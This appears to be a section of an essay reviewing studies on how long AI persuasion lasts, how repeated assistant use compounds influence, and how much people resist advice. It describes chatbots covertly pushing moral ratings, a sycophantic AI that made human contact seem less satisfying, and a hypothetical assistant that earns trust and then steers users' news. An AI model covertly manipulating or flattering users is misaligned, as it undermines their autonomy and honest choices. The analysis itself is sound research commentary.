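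Each person rated eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They discussed four of the situations with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

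| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle, and regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, since someone who gives an unusually high rating one day will tend to give a more moderate one the next time. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the situations from the neutral conversations into those people had rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Immediately after the chats, ratings had moved more with the persuasive chatbot than in these comparison groups, though the difference was only just significant in the lenient direction.

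Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in the comparison group also fell, without any persuasion. This narrowed the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings among the high ratings, which undercuts the claim that the effect grew stronger over time.

The neutral conversations were also about a different subject, so the study can't separate the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of spending five minutes thinking about the situation. Ratings of how much punishment people deserved changed inconsistently, which suggests the chats didn't alter participants' general moral outlook.

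The situations also didn't test deep convictions. The researchers chose ones that an earlier group had rated as moderately immoral, and that group's average confidence in its judgments was between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. Most people have never settled how wrong it is for a teammate to pass the ball only to his friends, so there is plenty of room for influence, as with Dana's hotels. An assistant that tried to persuade Dana that cruelty is fine would meet much more resistance.

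### Value priorities

A larger study looked at values themselves and did not try to persuade participants. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults write advice for three people facing real dilemmas. One had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked where they lived. After each piece of advice, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various values. The researchers then calculated how much each participant favored personal interests, such as achievement and freedom, over social ones, such as caring for others and keeping to tradition.

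Nobody used AI for the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 people first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed to help them think without recommending anything, and 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. People who talked with an AI shifted toward personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 SD) compared with the readers. All three AIs moved people in the same direction, mainly by raising the priority they gave to achievement and status.

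By the third dilemma, minutes later, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared and was between −0.06 and 0.08 points. This supports the skeptics, because a conversation whose effect on people's values fades within minutes hasn't changed what they want for long.

The results of Rahman and colleagues don't contradict those of Teng and colleagues. Teng's participants rated the same situations again and could remember their earlier answers or the chatbot's arguments. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after a new dilemma, so their participants had little from earlier to draw on.

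The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra thinking may have caused some of the shift. The researchers didn't score whether the advice favored the personal or the social side, so nobody knows whether the shift in values changed what participants recommended.

If shifts in taste also faded quickly, their importance would depend on when people decide. When Dana asks about political parties, the election may be weeks away, and any shift in her opinion would be gone by then. But she will probably book the hotel before she closes the conversation. If talking with the assistant has made comfort and status seem a little more important, that could be enough to make her pay for the Old Town, even if she would have chosen the Station an hour later.

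## How fast persuasion fades, and what repeated use changes

Skeptics can accept that a conversation with an AI moves people and still expect them to drift back to their old views afterward. If Dana would have booked a different hotel an hour later, skeptics could say that the assistant never really changed what she wants. Alan Gerber and colleagues, in 2011, and Seth Hill and colleagues, in 2013, found that the effects of televised campaign advertisements mostly disappear within days. If conversations with an assistant are similar, Dana's preferences may shift briefly but still give the assistant a fairly stable target.

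Most of the effect of AI persuasion fades quickly. Whether that makes it harmless depends on how much remains, whether people use the AI again before the effect is gone, and what they decide in the meantime.

### After a week, a month and ten months

Warmth toward a political party faded almost as fast as the advertising research would suggest. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes. For about half, the bot played a typical Republican and discussed environmental policy, while for the rest it debated whether cats or dogs are better. Participants then rated their warmth toward Republicans from 0 to 100.

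Right after the chat, people who had talked to the Republican bot were 9.75 points warmer than the others. A week later, the difference was 1.03 points, with an interval from −0.41 to 2.47, so the effect may have disappeared. But many of the later ratings were at or near zero, and an average describes such data poorly. When the researchers compared people's ranks (who was warmer than whom) instead of their ratings, about 21% of the effect remained. A follow-up of an earlier experiment with ten-minute chats found a similarly faint remaining effect. It seemed strongest among the most extreme partisans, but the researchers' preplanned test did not confirm this.

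Effects on policy opinions have faded less. In the UK study of 707 issues, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. The first chat had kept 36% of its immediate effect, and the second had kept 42%.

The longest follow-up covers the experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 did so. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points.

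The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, so it deserves a little less trust than the original experiments. But people came back at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a human, and the result held when the researchers adjusted for people who didn't return.

These results mostly support the skeptics. An average shift of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale will rarely reverse anyone's ranking of two policies, which was the test of whether influence is large enough to matter. But it is surprising that any shift remained, since the advertising studies would lead one to expect none. The shift came from a single conversation, typically 14 minutes long, that most of these people had held the better part of a year earlier.

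Hackenburg and his co-authors had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans'. Psychologists have found that attitudes fade faster when people adopt them without thinking them through, and the AI's long, rapid messages left people less time to think of objections. Yet about 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders'. This counts against the idea that the AI merely overwhelmed people for a quarter of an hour, but it doesn't show that AI persuasion lasts longer, because the estimate for humans is so uncertain that the true share could easily be as large as the AI's.

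The follow-up also addresses an older doubt about survey experiments, that participants move the slider to please the researchers. People are unlikely to keep doing that for ten months, so the part of the effect that lasted was probably real. The eleven points that disappeared are harder to interpret. Some people may have forgotten the arguments or heard good replies to them. Others may have moved the slider only to be polite, in which case the immediate effects measured in all these studies are too large.

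One AI effect lasted better than any of these. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the drop in their belief lasted until the follow-up two months later. A conspiracy theory often rests on a few factual claims, and someone who learns that one of them is false may have no reason to believe the theory again. An opinion about taxation depends on many considerations, and someone persuaded by one of them keeps hearing the others in the news. If this explanation is right, the effect on Dana's belief about the express bus should last as long as she remembers the timetable, while the effect on her general opinion of public transport might be gone in a month.

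The evidence on tastes and values from the last section is just as mixed. Moral judgments about specific situations stayed changed for two weeks in the small Hong Kong study, while the shift in value priorities among people writing advice disappeared within minutes. So AI influence does not fade at a single rate, and a skeptic who cites one of these studies should say which kind of influence it measured.

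### Decay slows down

About 40% of the effect was left after one month. A skeptic might assume that people keep losing 60% of whatever remains each month, so that the share left after $t$ months would be $0.4^t$. The table compares this assumption with what the follow-ups found.

| Time since the conversation | Share left if people lose 60% every month | Share that researchers found |
|---|---|---|
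| One week | 81% | 11–21% (warmth toward the other party) |
| One month | 40% | 36–42% (political issues) |
| Ten months | 0.01% | 14% (UK policies, AI), 5% (UK policies, humans) |

If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, 12.9 points would fall to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. The follow-up found 1.9 points. Statistical noise can't explain the gap, since even the bottom of the interval, 0.4 points, is 3% of the original effect. Some participants had waited only five months, but that can't explain it either, because only 1% of the effect would remain by then ($0.4^5$).

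The one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies. People in the earlier study talked with GPT-4o about 707 policies. Those in the later study discussed ten policies, mostly with newer and more persuasive models, all of which were instructed to provide facts. Either study's true curve might therefore pass well above or below the other's point. But the differences between studies would have to be enormous to turn 0.01% into 14%, so it is fairly safe to conclude that people lose most of the effect early and the rest slowly. As a rough estimate, going from 40% after one month to 14% after ten would mean keeping about 89% of what remained in each of the nine months between.

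The decline in an average can slow like this for two reasons. Everyone might lose most of the effect in the first weeks and keep a small remainder, or most people might return to their old view while a few change their minds for good. An average of 1.9 points could mean that everybody is about two points warmer toward a policy, or that one person in 25 is still almost 50 points warmer. In the first case, nearly everyone ranks the policies as they did before. In the second, an assistant that relied on what those few people used to want would be wrong about them. The published averages don't show which is closer to the truth.

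### What happens when people come back

Almost all of these figures describe one conversation, but an assistant's regular users have many. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues write that because the AI's advantage was so much smaller after ten months, the consequences of that advantage may depend on how often people talk with the AI. They list as an open problem whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or compound it.

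A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose one conversation moves a person by $E$ points, and a share $r$ of any effect is left a month later. If she has the same kind of conversation every month, then after the second one she has the new effect plus what is left of the old one, $E + rE$. After $n$ conversations the total is

$$S_n = E\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = E\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

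As $n$ grows, $r^n$ shrinks toward zero and the total levels off at

$$S = \frac{E}{1 - r}$$

With $E = 10$ and $r = 0.4$, the totals after the first four conversations are 10, 14, 15.6 and 16.2 points, and they approach 16.7. They level off because the person eventually loses as much between conversations as each new one adds. At the limit, her total is 16.7 just after each conversation and falls to 6.7 by the end of the month. Monthly renewal therefore makes the peak about two-thirds higher than after a single conversation, and it keeps her view from returning to where it started.

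How often someone uses an assistant matters far more than this example suggests. If the same decay applied evenly through the month, a daily user would keep 97% of the effect from one conversation to the next. The table's third column gives the level the formula then predicts.

| How often she has the conversation | Share left at the next one | Level with no ceiling | Level with a ceiling of 50 points |
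|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 40% | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| Weekly | 81% | 52 | 28 |
| Daily | 97% | 332 | 45 |

A shift of 332 points on a 100-point scale is impossible, so the model must be wrong for daily use. Each of its assumptions fails in different circumstances.

The first to go is the assumption that there is no ceiling. A person who starts at 50 can't move more than 50 points. The last column of the table repairs this by letting each conversation close a fixed share of the remaining distance, here a fifth, so that the first conversation still moves her 10 points. If $k$ is that share and $M$ is the room she has, the level becomes

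$$S = \frac{kM}{1 - r(1 - k)}$$

Under this version, monthly conversations have almost the same effect as before, and daily ones move her most of the way to the ceiling. A ceiling matters most for people who already mostly agree, and for strong opinions where the real limit is far below the end of the scale.

The model also assumes that effects add up, so that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. This fails if the assistant repeats itself. Someone who has heard the case for the express bus nine times will hardly be swayed by hearing it again, though it may remind her of points she had forgotten. In the experiments with debaters and AI, each extra claim within a conversation added less than the one before, and the same could well be true across conversations. But an assistant that talks with Dana about a different trip each week has new material each time.

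The assumption of no opposing influence fails when a rival source argues the other way. If that source moves Dana by the same amount in the opposite direction each month, the two effects cancel and she stays where she was. Such opposition is usual in political campaigns but not in conversations about hotels or back pain.

The value of $r$ may also depend on opposing influence. People probably drift back after a conversation partly because friends, news and habit pull them back, and the experiments measured decay in people who still had all of those. If Dana began to take more of her questions to an assistant and fewer to other people, less would pull her back and $r$ would rise. Nobody has measured this, but the effect on the limit would be large, because $E/(1-r)$ grows quickly as $r$ approaches 1. With $r = 0.4$ the limit is 1.7 times the effect of one conversation, and with $r = 0.8$ it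 is five times.

Finally, the model treats $r$ as constant, which the ten-month follow-up contradicts. If people keep 40% of an effect after the first month and 89% of the remainder each month after that, a ten-point effect renewed monthly grows to 36 points after a year, rather than 16.7, and would level off near 46. That limit depends heavily on the estimate of the ten-month effect, and using the ends of its interval gives anywhere from 26 to 93 points. These figures are not forecasts, but they show that the small part of an effect that persists, which looks negligible after one conversation, may matter more to a daily user than the larger part that fades.

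Skeptics can reasonably reply that multiplying an effect close to zero does little. In the eight-week field experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot, effects had plenty of time to build up, but people's views on economic policy barely moved. This result counts against any prediction that daily use must produce a large shift, but it doesn't show how the effects of conversations add up, because the policy may rarely have come up.

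A fairer test would bring people back to the same subject repeatedly. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) did this with 770 Italian adults. Each talked with one AI model about one topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation) once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments. The researchers have published all 3,080 conversations, so others can check whether the fourth session changed people as much as the first.

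Even these data would give only part of the answer. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in what people wrote rather than to argue for a particular view, and the study had no group that held neutral conversations. Participants also reported their own changes of opinion, which people often don't notice. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered completed everything to the researchers' standards, and those who strongly disliked arguing with a chatbot for four weeks presumably dropped out.

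### A month with an assistant

In most of the longer trials of assistants, people talk with an AI regularly, and researchers then ask what they think of it and of the humans they could have talked with instead. The AI isn't set up to argue for anything, but the results matter for the repetition model because people's attitudes toward the AI help determine how often they come back.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run with OpenAI. The final sample was 981 people who talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

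| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, start | Would choose AI, end | Would choose a human, start | Would choose a human, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The participants came to prefer AI more as a listener by using it, without being told it was better than a friend, and only if the conversations turned personal. The group with non-personal topics also used ChatGPT for a month and hardly changed, so familiarity with a chatbot alone doesn't explain the shift. The group that could discuss anything is the closest to ordinary use. Its shift toward AI was nearly as large as the personal group's, but its shift away from humans was smaller and not statistically significant.

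Three-quarters of all participants would still have chosen a human at the end, so skeptics can reasonably call the change modest. The comparison is also weaker because the groups differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment rarely produces a gap that wide in groups of a few hundred. Since the researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analyzed 981, a likely explanation is that people who disliked telling an AI about their lives dropped out of the personal group more often. The differences between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for initial preferences, but the adjustment can't fully make up for losing the people who were hardest to persuade.

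The same researchers also tested single five-minute conversations about an emotional experience. Afterward, 70.1% of people who had talked with an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of people who had talked with a human stranger. That gap of about 25 points is larger than the change a month of daily conversations produced. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the month-long study did not specify that the human would be a stranger, and most people would rather confide in a friend than a stranger. Still, there is no sign that 28 conversations had close to 28 times the effect of one.

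A three-week trial supports the same conclusion. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to an AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI at all. Participants with an AI talked to it every other day about personal matters such as relationships and habits. Each week, they rated how inclined they were to take such matters to the AI and to the people close to them.

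People generally favored those close to them, but those who had the affirming AI did so by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than those who had the neutral one. This difference appeared early and stayed about the same for the rest of the trial. The repetition model, with the monthly decay from the political studies, instead predicts that three weeks of contact should produce less than half of the final effect, with the gap still growing at the end. The early plateau suggests either that people soon reach a ceiling or that this kind of effect fades and renews itself within days.

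One measure, how well people felt their AI understood them, did keep growing slightly each week, and more so if the AI affirmed them. The researchers erased the chat history after every conversation, so the AI couldn't have come to understand them better in any ordinary sense. People with the affirming AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They spent just as much time with others, though, and a skeptic may fairly argue that a change in what people say about their friends is less serious than a change in how often they see them.

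Repeated use seems to matter more than personalization. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's AI received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the control group's received no information about the participants. Over the five days, all three groups grew to feel closer to the AI, rated it as more competent and became more willing to follow its advice. These changes mostly did not depend on whether the AI had information about them.

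On the first day, personalization made people less willing to take advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find it presumptuous when a stranger already seems to know them. Willingness then rose with each session, by about 0.08 standard deviations in the control group and faster among people whose AI had the questionnaire. The additive model assumes that each conversation has the same effect, but here each one made people somewhat more receptive to the next. If this continued, the model would underestimate the effect of repeated use, which would favor the alignment researchers' position.

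The trial lasted five days, too short to show whether the rise would continue. It also had no group that went without an AI, so we can't be sure how much of the rise came from the conversations rather than from getting used to the daily questions. About one in ten participants dropped out, and those who found the advice useless had the least reason to stay.

Longer trials are rare. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe controlled studies of chatbot use that run from three to twelve weeks. They warn that participants who know researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently from ordinary users, and that the people willing to take part may not be representative. They are most concerned about small influences spread over many conversations, which a test of any single conversation would miss.

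None of the trials described here followed people after they stopped using an AI regularly, so we don't know whether a preference for talking to one fades the way an opinion on housing policy does. This may not matter for most regular users, because they don't stop. Someone who prefers to take personal questions to an assistant will have more conversations with it, and each one renews whatever influence the assistant has. In the repetition model, the assistant would then affect how often people come back as well as what they think.

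### Choices that outlast the influence

Dana's opinion may return to where it was, but some effects of what she did in the meantime will remain. In the fundraising experiment, for example, a conversation with the AI led people to give more of their bonus to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people a new £1 bonus and asked again. Neither the earlier conversations with the AI nor those with the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people donated. The charity still had the extra money from the first round, even though the AI's influence had faded by the usual standard.

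If a person makes a decision $t$ months after a conversation, the influence on that decision is the initial effect $E$ times the share retained at $t$. If she can't reverse the decision, later decay makes no difference to it, so decay protects her only between the conversation and the choice.

In elections, a long time often passes between the persuasion and the vote. Canvassers in Ohio raised support for a Senate candidate in late August, but the effect had disappeared by November. But people usually consult an assistant because they are about to decide something, so the effect has hardly any time to fade. The decay figures come from studies that measured opinions weeks or months later, so they are weak evidence about decisions people make while the answer is still on the screen.

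An effect that is mostly gone in a week can still change what people do before it fades. Lira Luttges and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people, straight after a five-minute chat, had to choose between talking for three minutes with a real member of the other party and spending three minutes thinking about their own death. Among people who had chatted with a bot from the other party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had talked about cats and dogs. They then had to do what they had chosen. The warmth that led some of them to choose the conversation would mostly have faded in a few days, but by then they had already talked with someone they would otherwise have avoided.

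An experience like that can change what people want later, even after the original push has worn off. In single-conversation experiments by Shi and colleagues, some participants asked to talk with a human but got an AI. Afterward, they were more likely to choose an AI for next time than participants who asked for a human and got one. The research on choice that Kanwal and Tran cite suggests a similar effect, since people often come to like something more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. If an assistant persuades Dana to try the bus once, she may forget its argument within a month but keep taking the bus for years if she likes the ride. Her new preference would rest on her own experience, so it would be better informed than her old one, but she would still have acquired it because the assistant suggested the bus.

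A skeptic can reply that people don't make important decisions in one sitting. They take weeks to choose an apartment or a job, and they talk to family, sleep on it and change their minds. This is true, and it should reduce the effect of any single conversation. At the rate found in the study of political issues, a month of thinking would remove about 60% of that effect. But someone who spends a month looking for an apartment will probably ask her assistant about it more than once, and each conversation partly restores what the delay removed. The delay helps much more if she also hears from people with different views.

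How easily Dana can undo the choice also matters. If she signs up for a streaming service out of a passing enthusiasm, she can cancel it later and lose little money. A two-year lease, a tattoo or a resignation is much harder to undo. So far, researchers have tested AI influence on choices worth a pound or a few minutes, which people are least likely to make carefully and which matter least if they get them wrong. How strongly AI affects decisions that people can't take back is unknown.

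For such decisions, fading can make matters worse. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice at least ended up content with the fast food, because the assistant's influence on her lasted. Suppose that for a few weeks an assistant makes Dana care more about living near the center, and she signs a lease on a small, expensive apartment there. By the spring, she cares about space and quiet again, as she always had, but she has another twenty months on the lease. A skeptic who looked only at her long-run preferences would find no influence.

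## How far people resist advice

Advice has to change a person's mind before its effect can fade. Many skeptics doubt that AI advice will do so, because people trust their own judgment more than other people's advice and may trust a machine's advice even less. Psychologists have measured for decades how much weight people give advice, but mostly on questions with numerical answers.

### The weight of advice

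In the standard experiment, a person estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise her own. Researchers divide the distance she moved by the distance between her estimate and the adviser's:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose Dana guesses that a car repair will cost $100. A friend says $200, and she settles on $130. Her weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (200 − 100), or 0.3. Ignoring her friend would give 0, and adopting his figure would give 1.

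Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, which they call egocentric discounting. They also found that people judge an adviser's reputation quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Researchers later pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and estimated the average weight people gave to advice at 0.39. The true figure may be a little lower because studies that found less advice-taking seem to have gone unpublished.

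Skeptics can cite 0.39 as evidence of resistance, since 0.5 is the usual benchmark for sensible use of advice. The benchmark comes from the arithmetic of averaging. If Dana and her friend are equally accurate and their errors are independent, and she gives his estimate the weight $w$, her expected squared error is

$$(1-w)^2 + w^2$$

times what it would be without advice. This is lowest at $w = 0.5$, where it halves her error. At 0.39 it is 0.52, so she gets about 95% of the possible benefit. By this measure, the average person's resistance to an equally good adviser is mild. It costs more when the adviser is better. If the friend's typical error were half of Dana's, she should give him a weight of 0.8, and a weight of 0.39 would leave her with twice the squared error she could have had.

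The average may also mislead, because people often keep their first answer or fully adopt the adviser's instead of settling in between. If 39 people in 100 adopted the advice and the other 61 ignored it, the average weight would still be 0.39. This matters for preferences because Dana has to choose one hotel or another. An adviser who persuades 39 people in 100 to book a different hotel has reversed many rankings, even though the average suggests that people mostly resist advice. Researchers also usually count a move away from the advice as 0, which hides any backlash and raises the average.

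How much weight people give depends on what they know about the adviser and on the kind of question.

| Situation | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| Adviser described as high quality | 0.48 |
| Adviser described neutrally | 0.38 |
| Adviser described as low quality | 0.32 |
| Neutral adviser, question with a correct answer | 0.35 |
| Neutral adviser, uncertain or subjective question | 0.55 |

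People gave advice more weight the better they thought the adviser was, and the adviser's actual accuracy made no separate difference. The last two rows are awkward for skeptics, because questions about what to want resemble subjective questions, and people moved more than halfway toward the advice on those. But the subjective category included stock forecasts and ratings of services, which aren't quite preferences. An earlier experiment by Van Swol also found that people took less advice on matters of personal taste than on difficult factual questions.

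### Asking before forming a view

The formula needs an initial estimate, and people often consult an assistant because they don't have one. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked participants to estimate the calories in various foods using other people's opinions. Some participants could first form their own opinion, while the researchers withheld the information the rest needed to do so. Those without a prior opinion gave more accurate answers because they weighed the opinions they received evenly, while those with one stuck to it and wasted much of the information.

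This gives people who want accurate answers a reason to get advice before forming their own opinion. It also means that much of the resistance in these experiments comes from an opinion that the experimenter asked people to state. Dana has a view on what car repairs cost, but none on three hotels in a city she has never visited. If she asks her assistant about the hotels before looking at any of them, she has no ranking of her own to weigh against its recommendation.

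People who make a first estimate can still give AI advisers a good deal of weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 people made 32 forecasts each. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first judgment about one-third of the weight in their final forecasts. The paper presents this as a sign that the first judgment remains important, and it does. But one-third is also the weight each source would get if people trusted themselves and the two systems equally. Someone with several AI advisers can give her own judgment as much weight as each of theirs and still get most of her answer from AI.

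### Aversion to algorithms, and appreciation of them

The claim that people are especially wary of machines draws heavily on work by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In 2015 they reported what is now called algorithm aversion: people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, ordinary people gave the same advice more weight when they believed an algorithm had produced it.

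The two results are compatible. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence after seeing the algorithm make mistakes, which fits the finding that advisers lose a good reputation easily. Most of Logg's participants had seen no mistakes. A person may therefore start out trusting an algorithm and stop after seeing it make mistakes.

Both teams studied programs that produced a number, whereas a chatbot can explain its advice and answer follow-up questions. The early evidence on chatbots was mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes experiments in which people rated health messages or arguments lower when they believed an AI had written them. In one study, people considered an AI source less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. In another, people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a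 lawyer's.

More recent ratings mostly favor AI. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies with 210 participants in which experts ranked AI answers to people seeking advice about well-being above the most popular Reddit replies, including for warmth. Exceptions include a 2026 experiment by Babin and Chauhan, in which people preferred human advice in economic games and behaved more generously after receiving it.

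It isn't clear that people need an AI to justify its advice before they follow it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) states its main result in its title. Yet Akbulut and colleagues, in *Tailored to you*, cite a 2026 experiment by Landes and others in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. Perhaps people accept advice without reasons, as they would from a doctor in a hurry, but reject it when they can see that the reasons are poor. If so, they would seldom reject advice on these grounds from a fluent AI that always gives decent reasons.

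### The evolutionary argument

Skeptics can also explain why people should be hard to influence. In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for checking what they hear because they depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. Hugo Mercier, a member of that team, extended the argument in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. The checks described in *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, a leapsmag interview about the book, include whether a claim fits what we already believe, whether the speaker shares our interests and has proved competent and trustworthy, and whether the argument makes sense.

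Beth Barnes applies a similar idea to AI in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Our ancestors probably gained by manipulating others and by avoiding manipulation themselves, so we shouldn't expect there to be many easy ways to manipulate people now. She adds that deliberate attempts to develop extreme techniques, such as the CIA's MKUltra program, had little success. Put as an argument about assistants, the reasoning runs:

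1. People often gain by misleading others.
2. People whom others could easily mislead did worse, so humans evolved to check what others tell them.
3. These checks work on AI as well as they do on people.
4. Therefore, AI will find it hard to change what people want unless it gives them good reason to.

The history in the second premise is plausible but hard to confirm. Egocentric discounting looks like evidence for it, but Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel have a simpler explanation. Dana knows her own reasons for guessing $100 but not her friend's for guessing $200, so she gives her own guess more weight. In a 2011 exchange about their article, Mercier replied that both explanations could be true, since the habit may have survived because it protected people from misleading advice. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, similarly argues that participants would earn more in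 the experiments by taking more advice, but that trusting too much can be very harmful outside them.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel proposed a way to test whether people discount advice because they distrust advisers. If they do, the discounting should vanish when advisers' bonuses depend on how well the people they advise do. Mercier thought the result might not settle the matter, because people evolved among others whose interests partly conflicted with their own and may not recognize an adviser whose interests match theirs exactly. Still, if distrust causes discounting, people should discount advice less when they believe the adviser works for them, which is how companies present AI assistants.

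The third premise is the weakest, because an assistant can pass each check without giving good advice. Checking claims against existing beliefs does little to stop an assistant that mostly agrees with its user. An assistant has no visible rival interest, such as a commission, even if its developer has one. It is obviously competent on everyday questions. And while people may be good at judging whether an argument makes sense, participants in the experiments with expert persuaders couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. None of this requires people to be gullible. Mercier accepts that the checks don't always save people from trusting liars, and he told Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel that vigilance is what lets people trust others most of the time.

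Barnes makes much the same exception. Her evolutionary argument concerns short interactions with untrusted parties, and she thinks it might not hold for an assistant. In her example, an assistant gives reliable answers about everyday matters that users can check. They come to trust it on things they can't check, and eventually let it choose which news they read. Barnes estimated a roughly 30% chance that such an assistant would be built well before more general AI arrives, though she calls the figure very made-up. She also notes that a persuader doesn't have to change people's minds permanently if it becomes the source they trust most, because they will come back before the effect wears off.

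The evidence suggests that people resist even untrusted parties less than the theory predicts. The voters in Lin and colleagues' election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. Barnes's claim is about changing people's important actions, though, and no experiment has yet shown that a short chat with a stranger's AI can do that.

People also seem to check a source they have chosen less closely, and for good reason. Dana may have compared several assistants, found one that was right about train times and recipes, and stopped checking its answers on those subjects. If she rechecked everything, she would lose most of the benefit of using it. The risk is that she will also trust it about pensions, where a mistake may not show for decades.

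### Advice that people say they followed

The best evidence on what people do with an assistant's personal advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025). The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people across the UK. Most participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution.

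Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, which is hard to reconcile with strong resistance. The results also showed little sign of the extra caution that skeptics would expect when more is at stake. People followed more than 60% of the advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. People who called their problem very serious were less likely to say they had followed the advice than people with moderate problems, but 62% still did.

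These figures overstate the assistant's influence, however, because the researchers asked whether people followed the advice, not whether it changed their plans. If GPT-4o told Dana to go to bed earlier and she was already planning to, she would count as having followed its advice even though it hadn't influenced her. Her weight of advice would be 0/0, which is undefined. People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that they weren't only carrying out existing plans, but this was a correlation.

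The control group doesn't solve the problem. It was meant to show the effect of casual conversation, but its chatbot also gave advice about hobbies, at a rate of 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and 59.5% of the group said they had followed it. The 16-point gap is therefore the difference in how often people said they followed two kinds of advice. Measuring influence would require a group of people with the same problems who talked to nobody and later reported whether they had gone to bed earlier, called their sister or applied for the job.

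The answers were also self-reported, and some people may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had. But if people strongly resisted advice, this bias would have to be very large to produce a figure of 75%.

When GPT-4o could see a participant's questionnaire answers, the share who followed its advice rose slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Younger people and religious believers were more likely to follow the advice, as were people with more experience of chatbots. So that experience did not make people more resistant to the advice, though people who like advice from AI may use chatbots more.

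Following the assistant's advice didn't make people better off than chatting about hobbies. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed tips about hobbies. This counts against the assumption that people take an assistant's advice only when it serves them, although one conversation may be too little to improve a person's life.

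### Advice that changed nothing

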